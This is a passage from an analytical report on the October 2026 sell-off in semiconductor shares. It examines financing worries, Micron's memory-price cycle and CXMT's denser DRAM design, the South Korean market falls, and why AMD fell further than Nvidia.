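| Annual growth | Price-earnings ratio at a 9% required return | At 9.5% | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16.7 | 15.4 | −7.7% |
| 5% | 25.0 | 22.2 | −11.1% |
| 6% | 33.3 | 28.6 | −14.3% |

With 5% growth, even a small rise in the required return, from 9% to 9.2%, lowers the price by almost 5%. The two problems that Razaqzada described also compound. If the required return rises to 9.5% and investors cut their earnings estimate by 5% because they expect fewer chip orders, the $125 share falls to about $106, a loss of nearly 16%. This is close to the PHLX index's loss only because of the numbers chosen here, but the example shows that such a fall doesn't require a collapse in expected profits.

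However, this effect cannot explain most of October's losses. Higher required returns should lower nearly all share prices, especially those of fast-growing companies. Yet the PHLX index lost about six times as much as the S&P 500 in the week to 16 October. Chip shares are more sensitive to interest rates than the average share, but a gap that large suggests investors also had doubts about chip companies in particular.

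### Evidence that demand was still strong

TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both Nvidia and AMD, so its sales are a good measure of demand. On Thursday 15 October, it confirmed that its third-quarter revenue had grown 41% from a year earlier, to $46.7 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66%, and a supplier can't usually keep a margin that high when demand is weakening. TSMC's shares in Taiwan still fell 2% that day, according to *Chip Stock Selloff Deepens in Asia, Extends to Europe and US* (McKeever, 2026).

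On Wednesday, the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto chips, had reported higher profits than analysts expected. It raised the lower end of its 2026 sales forecast from €43 billion to €44 billion but left the upper end at €45 billion, which lifted the midpoint by only about 1%. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said some customers were interested in placing orders for 2029 and 2030. ASML's shares fell 6.5% on Thursday.

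Broadcom had been more optimistic in September. It raised its forecast for AI chip revenue in the year ending October 2027 to about $115 billion and expected about twice that the following year, according to UBS's *Can AI infrastructure spending sustain market confidence?* (2026). It had earned about $68 billion from AI chips since late 2023.

These figures are strong evidence that demand had not already weakened, but weaker evidence against the worry about financing. TSMC's revenue came from orders that customers had placed and paid for under earlier conditions, and customers interested in machines for 2030 can still change their minds. Broadcom's forecast depends on its customers' ability to raise money, which Broadcom's chief executive had just questioned.

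At an event in Berlin, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he expected the sell-off to pass because AI would transform every industry and country. He thought its benefits would soon outweigh investors' concerns. Huang may well be right about the technology, but the companies that paid for its data centers could still earn poor returns or run out of credit before the profits arrive.

Some strategists thought the pessimism itself was becoming risky. Brett Pachuba of the options research company SpotGamma said that good news from a company such as Meta or Google could revive demand for AI shares, and investors who had sold would then miss the gains. His argument depended on hyperscalers' results, which would start to come out on 21 October. Michael Hartnett of Bank of America instead expected investors to keep avoiding risk over the next few weeks because of AI, high interest rates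 and the US midterm elections.

### Raedler's warning about past investment booms

Raedler also warned that big capital cycles have usually "ended in disappointment", although the technology itself often did as well as people had hoped. In a capital cycle, high profits attract investment, companies build so much capacity that prices and profits fall, and investment then drops. For example, the railways built in Britain in the 1840s and the fiber-optic networks built in the late 1990s were useful for decades, but many of the people who invested in them lost money.

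The warning is a good answer to Huang because a technology can succeed without earning good returns for the people who finance it. It also applies to chip companies, even though they don't own the data centers. Their customers are still expanding, and when that expansion ends, chip sales can fall while people continue to use everything already built. Ehsan thought makers of chip-factory equipment were the most exposed, because chipmakers can quickly postpone new factories.

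The comparison with past investment booms, such as the railways, is much less useful as a forecast. There have been only a few booms of this size, and people remember the ones that ended badly better than those that faded quietly. Even if most booms end in disappointment, that is little help in predicting when. An investor who had sold chip shares in early 2026 because of this comparison would have missed a near doubling of SOXX in one quarter. The comparison also can't explain why the shares began to fall on 7 October, because it applied equally the day before.

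### Which explanations fit the timing?

News reports usually blamed each day's fall on that day's worst news. A better test of the cause is whether the news came before the fall and whether chip shares recovered when the news improved. The next table compares the main events with the PHLX index. Some of the index changes are calculated from published weekly and monthly figures.

| Date | Events | PHLX index |
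|---|---|---|
| 7–9 October | Firmus withdraws its listing on the 9th | −4.9% over three sessions |
| 12 October | Hock Tan and Lip-Bu Tan warn about financing | −2.7% |
| 13–14 October | On the 14th, high inflation figures, oil above $100 and CoreWeave down 15.5% | about −4.5% over two sessions |
| 15 October | TSMC reports strong results; South Korean shares plunge | about −0.9% |
| 16 October | Investors expect a rate rise less; CoreWeave down 11.9% | −3.8% |

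The start of the decline is the hardest part to explain. Neither the remarks in Singapore nor the inflation figures can have started it, because the index had already lost 4.9% before the panel and about half of its eventual loss before the inflation report. Treasury yields and AI debt were already high, and Firmus was struggling to sell its shares, so investors may have become uneasy gradually. The index had also just risen 4.7% in four sessions, so some of them had profits to take.

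Hock Tan's remarks fit the timing better on 12 October itself. KSL's *Broadcom CEO says biggest hurdle in AI-fuelled tech growth is capital*, a short Reuters report, appeared hours before US trading began. The index fell 2.7% that day, Intel 3.2% and Broadcom only 1.9% (박, 2026, *브로드컴 CEO "AI 성장 걸림돌은 반도체 아닌 자본"*). It would be odd for a warning about Broadcom's customers to hurt Broadcom less than its rivals, so something else probably contributed. One candidate is a report about the Chinese memory maker CXMT that hit memory shares at the start of the same week.

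Inflation and interest rates are a plausible cause of Wednesday's losses, but the link is weaker than many reports suggested. The jump in Treasury yields had reversed by the end of the day. Phillips and Peck suggested that worries about AI had led investors to buy government bonds for safety. If so, the fall in AI shares was pushing yields down, which is the reverse of the usual explanation that higher yields hurt shares.

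Friday's fall is even harder to attribute to interest rates. Kevin Warsh, the chair of the Federal Reserve, gave no hint of a rate rise in a speech in Bangkok, and the market-implied chance of an October rise fell from about 28% to 17%, according to EconoTimes' *Wall Street Falls as AI Stocks Slide and Oil Prices Surge* (2026). The ten-year yield slipped to 5.09%. If rates had been the main concern, chip shares should have recovered, but they had one of their worst days of the sell-off.

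CoreWeave fits the daily pattern better. Its two very bad days were both bad days for chip shares, and on Friday its shares fell sharply even though the outlook for interest rates had improved. This suggests that investors worried mostly about who would lend to AI companies, and less about the general level of rates. It doesn't prove that CoreWeave's fall caused the losses in chip shares, because the same investors may have sold both for the same reason.

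Jeffrey Favuzza of Jefferies mentioned Hock Tan's remarks in a note on 13 October, but thought the bigger issue might be uncertainty before an investor day at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. According to 金融界, most investors were hoping for a target of more than $80 billion in annual recurring revenue, which is a company's current regular sales scaled up to a year. Anthropic's revenue matters to chipmakers because companies like it rent much of the new computing capacity, and their revenue ultimately has to pay for it.

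Favuzza was explaining falls that had already happened, and his account is difficult to test. Nervousness has no clear starting date, and fear of a disappointing revenue target would lower chip shares in the same way as fear about financing. But Continuum Economics' *AI Equities* had raised the idea before October, arguing that a long delay to the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could cause a correction in AI shares.

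Anthropic listed its shares in November at a value of nearly $2 trillion, but the Nasdaq fell 2% the same day, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO S-1 quietly undermines Nvidia's AI chip dominance* (2026). If doubts about Anthropic had been the main reason for the October losses, a listing at that price should have brought some relief, unless investors had found other reasons to sell by then.

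## Why did Micron and the other memory makers fall?

Doubts about financing hurt every chip company in October, but the memory makers fell further than most. Their profits depend on a market price that can rise or fall severalfold. The average price of Micron's memory had roughly quadrupled in a year, and it had just reported record profits. On the weekend of 10 and 11 October, a Chinese competitor announced progress on a denser memory chip, which gave investors a new reason to doubt that the boom would last.

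### How memory prices work

Ordinary DRAM from different makers is nearly interchangeable because it follows the same industry standards, so no maker can charge much more than the others. HBM is a partial exception because each version has to work with a particular AI processor.

Memory supply barely changes in the short run because a new factory costs many billions of dollars and takes years to build and equip. Once a factory is running, most of its costs are fixed, so the owner keeps production high even when prices are low. Buyers don't respond much to price either, because a company that has bought expensive GPUs can't use them without memory.

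Small imbalances therefore move the price a long way. Economists measure buyers' response with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity they buy divided by the percentage change in price. Suppose it is 0.25 (ignoring the minus sign), so that a 10% lower price leads buyers to take 2.5% more memory. If supply then grows 5% faster than demand, the price has to fall by about 20% before buyers take the extra chips:

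fall in price ≈ extra supply / elasticity = 5% / 0.25 = 20%

A 5% shortage would raise the price by about as much. The true elasticity is uncertain, but the accounts Micron (2026) published in June fit this pattern. Quarterly revenue rose from $9.30 billion to $41.46 billion in a year, while the cost of goods sold rose only from $5.79 billion to $6.40 billion. If the cost of making each chip stayed the same, Micron sold about 10% more chips at four times the price. Chips usually get cheaper to make, so volume may have grown somewhat more, but most of the extra revenue came from higher prices.

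Prices also rose for memory outside AI products. In the Micron division that sells memory for phones and personal computers, the gross margin rose from 24% to 87%, while the cloud division, which includes HBM, reached 83%. HBM uses roughly three times as much silicon per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, so making more of it leaves less factory space for other memory, and phone makers have to pay more.

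When prices and profits are high, each memory maker expands. The new factories open at around the same time, which eventually creates too much supply and pushes prices down. Fixed costs don't fall with prices, so profits fall by a larger percentage. In the quarter to May 2025, when Micron's operating margin was 23%, a 10% lower price would have cut its operating profit by 43%. In the last downturn, in fiscal 2023, Micron's revenue halved and it lost $5.8 billion. By 2026 it was building quickly again, spending $19.6 billion on property and equipment in the nine months to May, nearly twice as much as a year earlier.

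### Micron's record results

Micron reported its results for the quarter to August on 30 September, a week before the chip index began its losing streak. *Micron almost quadruples its revenue thanks to AI's insatiable demand* (Wheatley, 2026) puts revenue at $54.23 billion, above the $51.07 billion analysts expected. Adjusted earnings, which leave out stock-based pay and some other items, were $33.42 per share, eleven times the $3.03 of a year earlier (Micron, *Record fiscal Q4 and full-year revenue driven by AI data center growth*, 2025).

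The largest increase came from the division that sells to data center customers other than the biggest cloud companies. Its revenue grew more than elevenfold to $18.0 billion, according to *마이크론, 4분기 매출 73조…1년 새 4.8배 '사상 최대'* (박, 2026). Micron's net income for the full fiscal year was $85.0 billion.

The next table shows how quickly the figures changed. The last row gives the midpoint of Micron's forecast.

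| Quarter ending | Revenue | Growth since previous quarter | Adjusted gross margin | Adjusted earnings per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | $23.9 billion | +75% | 74.9% | $12.20 |
| May 2026 | $41.5 billion | +74% | 84.9% | $25.11 |
| August 2026 | $54.2 billion | +31% | 87.0% | $33.42 |
| November 2026 (forecast) | $61.5 billion | +13% | 86.25% | $38.15 |

The forecast was well above analysts' estimates of $57 billion in revenue and $35.40 in earnings per share. Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026) adds that Micron expected supply to tighten further in 2027 and 2028.

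But the table also shows that growth was slowing quickly and that Micron expected its gross margin to slip for the first time in the boom. The slowdown looks real even if Micron's forecasts are cautious. In June it forecast revenue of $50 billion for the August quarter, then beat that by 8.5%. If it beat its November-quarter forecast by the same percentage, revenue would grow 23%, still slower than the August quarter's 31%. The expected margin dip means much less, because Micron had also forecast about 86% for the August quarter and then achieved 87%.

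### How the shares could fall after record profits

Micron's shares barely moved in the first hours after the results. Wheatley said this was because most investors had already expected excellent figures. Good news raises a share price only if it is better than investors expected, and Micron's shares had already gained more than 500% in twelve months.

A single quarter's earnings also make up little of a share's value. Micron traded at about $984 at midday on 12 October, and its record quarterly earnings of $33.42 a share were 3.4% of that price. The rest depended on what Micron would earn later, including after new factories started running. Investors could accept every figure in the September report and still pay less for the shares if they expected the shortage to end sooner.

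Micron's shares fell 14.6% in the week before 19 October, or about $150, which is more than the company would earn per share in a year at its August pace. The dollar figure is based on *Memory Stocks Rally as Tech Selloff Unwinds* (Moadel, 2026), which gave a price of $916.43 on the morning of 19 October, after a 4% gain. That implies a close of about $881 the previous Friday.

Micron's operating costs, including the cost of making the chips, were about $10.5 billion in the August quarter. With the same costs and sales volume, a 10% lower memory price would reduce operating profit by only 12%, because the margin was so wide. But if the price dropped to a quarter of its August level, which would do little more than reverse the rise of the year to May, operating profit would fall by 93%. Investors were therefore worried less about the first price cut than about how far prices might eventually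 fall, which is also why the shares had a low price-earnings ratio.

### CXMT's denser memory chip

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker. Its president, Cao Kanyu, told an industry conference in Shanghai that the company had made "key progress" on a design called 4F², according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Micron Stock Dips 4% On Chinese Competitor's Breakthrough* (2026). CXMT planned to introduce a server memory product based on the design before the end of 2026. The product would follow DDR5, the standard that current servers use.

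DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor, with a transistor as the switch. The name 4F² gives the area of this cell, where F is the width of the smallest feature the factory can make. Today's standard cell covers 6F², or six squares with sides of length F. In a 4F² cell, the transistor stands upright above or below the capacitor, so the cell needs only four squares.

If each cell took up a third less area, 50% more cells would fit in the same space. The gain for a whole chip is smaller because control circuits take up part of it. If cells cover 60% of the chip, the new layout shrinks the chip by 20%, and each wafer yields about 25% more memory.

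The design could be especially useful to CXMT because it stores more data without requiring finer features. Export controls prevent CXMT from buying ASML's most advanced machines, which print the finest features. However, upright transistors are hard to manufacture reliably, and SK Hynix and Samsung have been working on similar cells for years.

A modest increase in Chinese output could still affect prices everywhere. Suppose CXMT made 10% of the world's DRAM and raised its output by 25% by moving all its production to the new design. World supply would rise by 2.5%, and with the elasticity of 0.25 used above, the price would fall by about 10%. This could happen even if American cloud companies bought no CXMT chips, because Chinese customers who switched from Samsung to CXMT would leave Samsung with more chips to sell to everyone else.

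That is a possible result over several years, and CXMT had announced neither mass production nor a large customer for the new product. ChinaTechNews.com also cited two reasons for doubt from other publications:

- *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that CXMT's technology was two to three generations behind that of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron.
- *Barron's* noted that CXMT's chips cost as much as Korean or Western ones despite being less advanced, which makes it hard to win customers.

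The technology gap is the stronger objection. Chips two generations behind store less data per wafer, so the new layout might only help CXMT catch up. The point about prices is weaker, because even a supplier of inferior chips can charge the full market price during a shortage. If the shortage ended, CXMT could cut its prices to keep its factories busy.

CXMT also had the means to expand. It had raised $8.6 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai in July, its fifth-generation DRAM had entered mass production in September, and its production capacity was approaching Micron's. These developments threatened memory prices more than the new cell design did, but investors knew about them before the conference in Shanghai.

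### How much of the fall did CXMT cause?

The timing fits well for Micron, whose October loss came almost entirely in the week after the announcement. Hindustan Times' *Why are Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung stocks falling?* (2026) connected the falls directly to CXMT, even though demand from AI customers remained strong. *SK Hynix Sinks 5% as China's CXMT Aims at Server Memory* (Moadel, 2026) gave the same reason for further losses on Wednesday 14 October, when Micron was down 3% in the early afternoon.

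CXMT's announcement explains SK Hynix's fall less well. The company's US-listed shares had already been falling for a week before the market could react to the announcement, so something else must have started the decline.

Companies that don't compete with CXMT fell as well. Moadel (2026), in *Micron Falls 5% as China's CXMT Targets Server Memory; SanDisk Drops 4%*, reported that Sandisk was falling almost as fast as Micron before trading opened on Tuesday, although it makes flash storage and no server DRAM. Western Digital, which makes hard disks and so can't lose sales to a new DRAM cell, was down 2% on Monday and 4% on Wednesday.

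Investors may have been selling everything connected with data storage, either because they owned it through the same funds or because they doubted that data center spending would continue. Broadcom's Hock Tan made the remarks about scarce capital on the same Monday, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the CXMT news. The two also compound each other, since CXMT could add supply and a lack of financing could reduce demand, both of which would push memory prices down.

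### The sell-off in South Korea

South Korea has the world's two largest memory makers, and its stock market fell much more sharply than the American one. *The China Chip Shock* (Heffernan, 2026) cites CNBC figures showing that SK Hynix lost more than 10% on Tuesday 13 October. McKeever reported that SK Hynix fell another 11% in Seoul on Thursday and Samsung lost 9.5%. If Tuesday's fall was also in Seoul, SK Hynix's two losses compound to about 20%.

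The Kospi, South Korea's main share index, closed 7.6% lower on Thursday. The exchange halted trading during the session. The exchange's rules require a 20-minute pause when the index has fallen 8%, so the Kospi must have recovered slightly by the close.

These losses are good evidence that the selling centered on memory makers. The index of memory-chip shares also fell about one and a half times as much as the PHLX index that week. Nvidia and other AI processor designers generally fell less, even though they depend on the same data centers.

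Worries about memory were also only part of the reason Korean shares fell. On Thursday, SK Hynix and Samsung lost about 10% on average and the Kospi fell 7.6%. To cause that fall on their own, the two companies would have needed to make up about three quarters of the index. Their combined weight was almost certainly smaller than that, so many other Korean shares must have fallen too. The high US inflation figures had come out on Wednesday after the Korean market closed, so Thursday was Korean investors' first chance to react there. McKeever attributed that day's selling mainly to inflation and AI debt, and the falls earlier in the week to CXMT.

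### Was demand still intact?

Dave Maza, chief executive of the fund company Roundhill Investments, thought investors had become too gloomy. He said sentiment had turned against memory shares because of competition, Hock Tan's remarks and the wider economy, 鲍 reported. But demand was still strong. Memory supply was sold out through 2027, and some customers were already asking for chips for 2028. Roundhill runs a fund that invests in memory companies, so Maza had an interest in defending them.

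Micron had said something similar, though more cautiously. On 30 September its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told analysts that a large part of Micron's HBM for 2027 was sold, at much higher prices than in 2026. He could not see when supply and demand would return to balance. HBM buyers usually agree on prices well in advance, so his statement was useful evidence about 2027. But HBM is only part of Micron's cloud division, which brought in 30% of revenue in the August quarter.

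For most other memory, "sold out" refers only to quantity, and the price can still change. A company can have a buyer for every chip it will make next year and still earn much less than it expects. Orders can also exaggerate demand during a shortage, because customers who fear going without ask for more than they need. The strength of Maza's reply therefore depends on the contracts behind the orders.

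### How firm are Micron's contracts?

In June 2026, Micron announced 16 long-term supply contracts, which it calls Strategic Customer Agreements. Shilov (2026) reported that they were worth $100 billion in total. Four of the customers were very large, three were medium-sized and nine were smaller companies in the car industry. Contracts with the large and medium-sized customers typically run from 2026 to the end of 2030, and those with car companies generally last three years.

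The contracts are fairly firm on volume. They are take-or-pay, so customers must pay for the agreed quantity even if they no longer want it. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) described the $100 billion as the minimum revenue that Micron could legally enforce. Customers had backed it with about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. According to Fortune (2026), customers who walk away don't get their money back.

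Those guarantees cover a little over a fifth of the minimum. To collect the rest, Micron would have to rely on its customers' willingness to pay or take them to court. Before 2008, many solar-panel makers signed long take-or-pay contracts for silicon, and some renegotiated or broke them when the price collapsed. Micron's largest customers can afford to pay, but suppliers are usually reluctant to sue companies whose future orders they need.

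The contracts also left most of Micron's output uncovered. The 16 agreements covered about 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND volume, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript* of the company's June call with analysts. Micron expected such contracts to cover about half or more of its revenue once it had signed them all.

Reports disagreed about how the contracts set prices. Fortune described "rigid pricing terms", while Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* described prices that reset every quarter in line with the market. On the June call, Micron said the largest agreements generally set a ceiling price for existing products. A contract can have both a ceiling and quarterly resets, but neither fits well with a rigid price.

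The amounts support Futurum Group's description. The contracts guarantee Micron at least $100 billion over five years, or $20 billion a year. They cover at least a fifth of its volume, and a fifth of its sales at the August quarter's prices and pace would bring in about $43 billion a year. The guaranteed prices are therefore probably less than half of the August level, if deliveries are spread evenly over the five years. This estimate is rough because some contracts are shorter and Micron may charge these customers less than others.

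Contracts like these guarantee some income even in a deep slump, so they would help Micron avoid another year like 2023, but they would not preserve an 87% gross margin. Maza was probably right that customers would take all the memory available in 2027, but investors could agree and still sell because they expected lower prices in 2028 or 2029.

### Goldman Sachs on Micron

Goldman Sachs had a more specific concern that Micron might be left out as Sandisk and SK Hynix moved ahead in flash memory for AI processors, Moadel reported on 19 October. The technology is probably high-bandwidth flash, which Sandisk and SK Hynix agreed in 2025 to develop together. It stacks NAND chips next to a processor, much as HBM stacks DRAM.

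NAND holds far more data than DRAM for the same money, but it is slower and wears out after many rewrites. It could still suit the parameters of an AI model, which a processor reads constantly while answering users but rarely changes. If the technology works well, AI companies could keep larger models close to their processors and buy less HBM for each one. Sandisk would gain a new market, and SK Hynix could make up for some lost HBM sales. Micron would face lower HBM demand without a comparable product.

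Micron also sells flash memory, however. Moadel put its revenue from data-center solid-state drives, which use NAND, at nearly $10 billion in the August quarter, or about 18% of the total. Micron could also develop its own high-bandwidth flash, and the technology is still unproven in large data centers.

Goldman's ranking also doesn't match how the shares moved during the sell-off. Micron fell less than the index of memory shares in the week to 16 October, and SK Hynix had some of the heaviest losses. Investors were selling the whole memory industry and seem to have paid little attention to which company had the best flash technology.

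## Why did AMD fall further than Nvidia?

AMD fell 5.95% on Friday 16 October, while Nvidia fell 1.43%. Over the eight sessions, AMD lost about 19%. Nvidia had closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October (Dow Jones, *Nvidia on Track for Lowest Close Since July 2025*, 2026). On the morning of the 16th, it stood at $218.10, up 0.4% (Moadel, *Intel and AMD Drop 3% as Rotation Out of AI Chip Stocks*, 2026). Given its loss for the day, it must have closed near $214, about 10.5% below the record.

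AMD's percentage loss was nearly twice Nvidia's. Nvidia still lost more market value, about $600 billion compared with about $200 billion for AMD, because it is a far larger company.

### Was the gap unusual?

By the same calculation, AMD closed near $528 on 16 October. It had closed on the 6th at or just below $649.42, its highest close of the past year. The next table compares the two companies' losses during the sell-off and on two other bad days. The June figures are rounded.

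| | AMD (% lost) | Nvidia (% lost) | AMD's loss divided by Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June | almost 11 | about 6 | 1.8 |
| First seven sessions, to 15 October | about 13.5 | about 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 16 October | 5.95 | 1.43 | 4.2 |
| All eight sessions | about 19 | about 10.5 | 1.8 |
| 22 October | 8.1 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

The figures for 22 October come from Kearing's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 8.1%* (2026) and *NVIDIA (NASDAQ:NVDA) Stock Falls 4.4%* (2026).

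Over the whole losing streak, AMD fell about as much relative to Nvidia as it did on the other two days. Two days are a small sample, but they suggest that AMD's shares usually fall much more than Nvidia's when investors sell chip stocks. Equibles put AMD's annualized volatility at 73%, which corresponds to a typical move of about 13% over eight sessions. AMD's 19% loss was well above that but not extraordinary.

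About half of the final gap between AMD and Nvidia opened on Friday. If AMD had lost 1.8 times as much as Nvidia that day, it would have fallen only 2.6%, but it fell further. AMD's loss was close to those of Intel, Micron and Marvell, while Nvidia was the exception. Nvidia's smaller loss on one day is weak evidence of anything lasting, and its shares still fell more than 6% over the week.

### Was there bad news about AMD?

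Bad news about AMD's own business doesn't seem to have triggered the fall. On 8 October, Bannon (2026) collected the week's stories about the company in *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Price Down 3.9%*, and most were favorable. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, was talking to Samsung and SK Hynix, which could help AMD secure scarce memory and factory capacity. The main negatives were high Treasury yields, expensive oil and investors moving out of highly valued AI shares.

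Bannon also mentioned heavy selling by AMD insiders, but executives often schedule such sales months ahead. AMD had agreed in late September to buy World Labs, an AI company, for about $8.2 billion in new shares. That would add less than 1% to the share count, and AMD's share price rose about 7% in the first days of October, so the purchase is unlikely to have caused the fall.

Moadel attributed Friday's selling to doubts about how companies would finance AI infrastructure, and the Altoona Mirror gave much the same reason. AMD's later results are also evidence against a hidden problem at the company. On 3 November it reported third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, above the $13.09 billion that analysts expected.

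### Could selling through sector funds explain it?

Heavy selling of a sector fund can push down a company's shares without any news about the company. When investors want to sell more SOXX shares than others want to buy, trading firms buy the surplus, exchange it for the company shares the fund holds, and sell those. They sell each company's shares roughly in proportion to its weight in the fund.

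Withdrawals from SOXX could hurt AMD more than Nvidia because the fund's weight caps give the two companies similar weights despite their very different sizes. At the August weights, $1 billion of withdrawals leads to sales of about $82 million of AMD shares and $94 million of Nvidia shares. Investors normally trade about $21 billion of AMD shares and $33 billion of Nvidia shares a day. Relative to normal trading, the sales are about 1.4 times as large for AMD.

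But the September reset may have cut AMD's weight to about 4%. If it did, and if it put Nvidia's at 8%, the sales would put more pressure on Nvidia's shares than on AMD's.

SOXX's sales of AMD shares also look too small to explain AMD's larger fall. If investors had withdrawn a tenth of the fund's roughly $48 billion over the eight sessions, it would have sold about $395 million of AMD shares, or 0.2% of normal trading in them over that time.

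Leveraged funds add to the selling. A fund that promises three times an index's daily return has to sell after a fall, because its assets shrink faster than its exposure to the index:

required sales = assets × 3 × (3 − 1) × fall in the index

With $10 billion in assets and a 3.8% fall, the fund has to sell about $2.3 billion of exposure. AMD has a weight of 8%, so its share of that is less than $200 million, still under 1% of a normal day's trading.

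So fund withdrawals alone probably didn't cause AMD's fall. Many investors must also have sold chip shares directly or stopped buying them. That explains why AMD fell without bad news of its own, but not why it fell further than Nvidia.

### AMD's earlier gains

From the start of 2026 to 6 October, AMD's share price roughly tripled, SOXX nearly doubled and Nvidia rose 28%. Over the next eight sessions, those with the larger gains fell further. AMD lost about 19%, SOXX 16.3% and Nvidia 10.5%.

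This fits Ehsan's suggestion that investors were unwinding popular positions. Someone who had bought AMD in January could sell after a 10% drop and still make a large profit. Analysts also saw little room for further gains. According to Google, their average price target in early October was $662.38, only 2.9% above the price at the time, although Citi had just set a target of $800.

But a large past gain doesn't by itself make a share fall. If AMD's expected profits had risen as fast as its share price, the shares would have been no more expensive relative to earnings than in January. Only part of the gain came from higher expected profits, and the rest came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings.

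### AMD's high valuation

AMD earned $2.65 per share in 2025, so its year-end price of about $214 was 81 times that year's earnings. By 6 October, its earnings over the latest four reported quarters had grown by nearly half, to about $3.89 per share. The share price had risen faster, to about 167 times those earnings, compared with about 30 times for Nvidia.

Trailing ratios exaggerate how expensive AMD was, because investors expected its profits to grow quickly and accounting charges from past acquisitions reduced its reported earnings. Analysts expected adjusted earnings of $1.95 per share for the third quarter. Annualized, that put AMD at 83 times earnings. A true forward ratio would have been lower still, because it would include the growth expected in 2027.

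AMD had set a long-term target of $20 in annual adjusted earnings per share and said in August that it expected to exceed this significantly. On 6 October, AMD's shares cost 32 times this target, which it hoped to reach in a few years, while Nvidia's shares cost about the same multiple of what it had already earned.

Higher interest rates reduce the value of distant profits more than that of near ones, but this effect is too small to explain the gap. If AMD were three years behind Nvidia, a rise in investors' required return from 9% to 9.5% would lower AMD's value relative to Nvidia's by only about 1.4%.

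Doubts about growth have a larger effect. Suppose investors expect one company's annual earnings to grow from $7.80 to $20 per share, as AMD's might, and another's to grow from $10 to $15. They then decide that each will achieve only 90% of the growth:

| | Current earnings | Expected earnings | Revised expectation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with AMD's growth | $7.80 | $20.00 | $18.78 | −6.1% |
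| Slower-growing company | $10.00 | $15.00 | $14.50 | −3.3% |

If the multiples stay the same, the faster-growing company loses almost twice as much value from the same doubt. The second company's figures are invented, so the example can't show how much of AMD's loss came from this effect. But it explains why a widespread worry about AI spending could hurt AMD more than Nvidia.

A share with a low ratio could also fall sharply, though. Micron traded at only about seven times its latest quarterly earnings, annualised, but lost 14.6% in the week to 16 October. AMD lost about 13% that week, judging by its Monday price in Bannon's *Advanced Micro Devices (NASDAQ:AMD) Stock Falls 2.3%* (2026). AMD's ratio was high because investors expected much larger profits later, so its price, like Micron's, depended heavily on how much customers would spend in the next few years.

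### AMD's agreements with OpenAI and Meta

Much of AMD's expected growth depended on two very large supply agreements, one with OpenAI (AMD, 2025) and one with Meta (AMD, 2026). Both orders are measured in gigawatts of electrical power for the data centers that will use the chips. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 6 October 2025 | 24 February 2026 |
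| Size | 6 gigawatts | Up to 6 gigawatts |
| First gigawatt | Deployment to begin in the second half of 2026 | Shipments to begin in the second half of 2026 |
| Revenue AMD expected | Tens of billions of dollars in total | At least $10 billion per gigawatt |
| Warrant | Up to 160 million AMD shares | Up to 160 million AMD shares |

AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, told analysts on a call that revenue from Meta would be "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" (AMD, 2026). Six gigawatts would therefore bring in at least $60 billion, nearly twice AMD's total revenue in 2025.

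A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares at a set price. OpenAI's price is one cent per share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*, so AMD is in effect giving OpenAI shares in return for orders. OpenAI receives the first part of the warrant with the first gigawatt, and more as it buys more. AMD's share price must also reach targets of up to $600, Tom's Hardware reported. The two warrants together could add about 20% to AMD's 1.64 billion shares, which would leave existing shareholders with a smaller part of the profits.

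AMD gave no payment terms in either announcement. Meta can pay partly from its advertising business, but OpenAI needed outside financing. OpenAI could eventually sell the AMD shares covered by its warrant to pay for AMD's products. At $649 a share, the 160 million shares would be worth about $104 billion, while six gigawatts of chips would cost at least $60 billion if OpenAI pays the same price as Meta.

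Under the arrangement, OpenAI's financing depends partly on AMD's share price. The fall to $528 took the price back below $600 and reduced the potential value of OpenAI's warrant by about $19 billion. The immediate effect was probably small, because most of the warrant's shares depend on purchases that are years away, but a long slump in AMD's share price could make it harder for OpenAI to pay for later orders.

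AMD may also have taken on some of its customers' risk. Its February announcement listed "AMD's ability to satisfy financial obligations under guarantees and other commercial commitments" among the risks to its forecasts. The OpenAI announcement four months earlier didn't list this risk. A guarantor has to pay if the borrower doesn't. However, AMD gave no amounts, and companies include many unlikely problems in these lists.

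In October, most of the deliveries were still to come. AMD planned to expand production of Helios, its cabinet-sized system of AI and server processors, in the fourth quarter. Meta was still testing its first systems in early November, according to *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장"* (박, 2026). A delay or funding problem could therefore affect the largest part of AMD's expected growth before the company had earned much from it.

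AMD was less dependent on these two customers than the size of the agreements suggests. In August, AMD (2026) also named Anthropic, Microsoft and Oracle among the companies installing Helios. AMD was also already growing quickly without the big deliveries. Kovar (2026) reported in *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* that its server sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled in the third quarter.

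Nvidia had many of the same customers as AMD. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had agreed to use millions of Nvidia's chips days before it signed with AMD. Nvidia was also more directly exposed to CoreWeave, as both a supplier and an investor. Yet on 16 October, when CoreWeave fell 11.9%, Nvidia fell much less than AMD. If worries about weak customers had been the main reason AMD fell further, Nvidia should have done worse that day.

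Trading on 12 October doesn't support the customer explanation either. Hock Tan used OpenAI as his example when he warned about scarce capital that day. AMD still had a large OpenAI order to deliver, but its shares were down only 2.3% around midday, while the PHLX index closed down 2.7%. The late deliveries probably made AMD's growth seem less certain, but there is little sign that investors suddenly lost confidence in OpenAI's order.

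### Trust in the market leader

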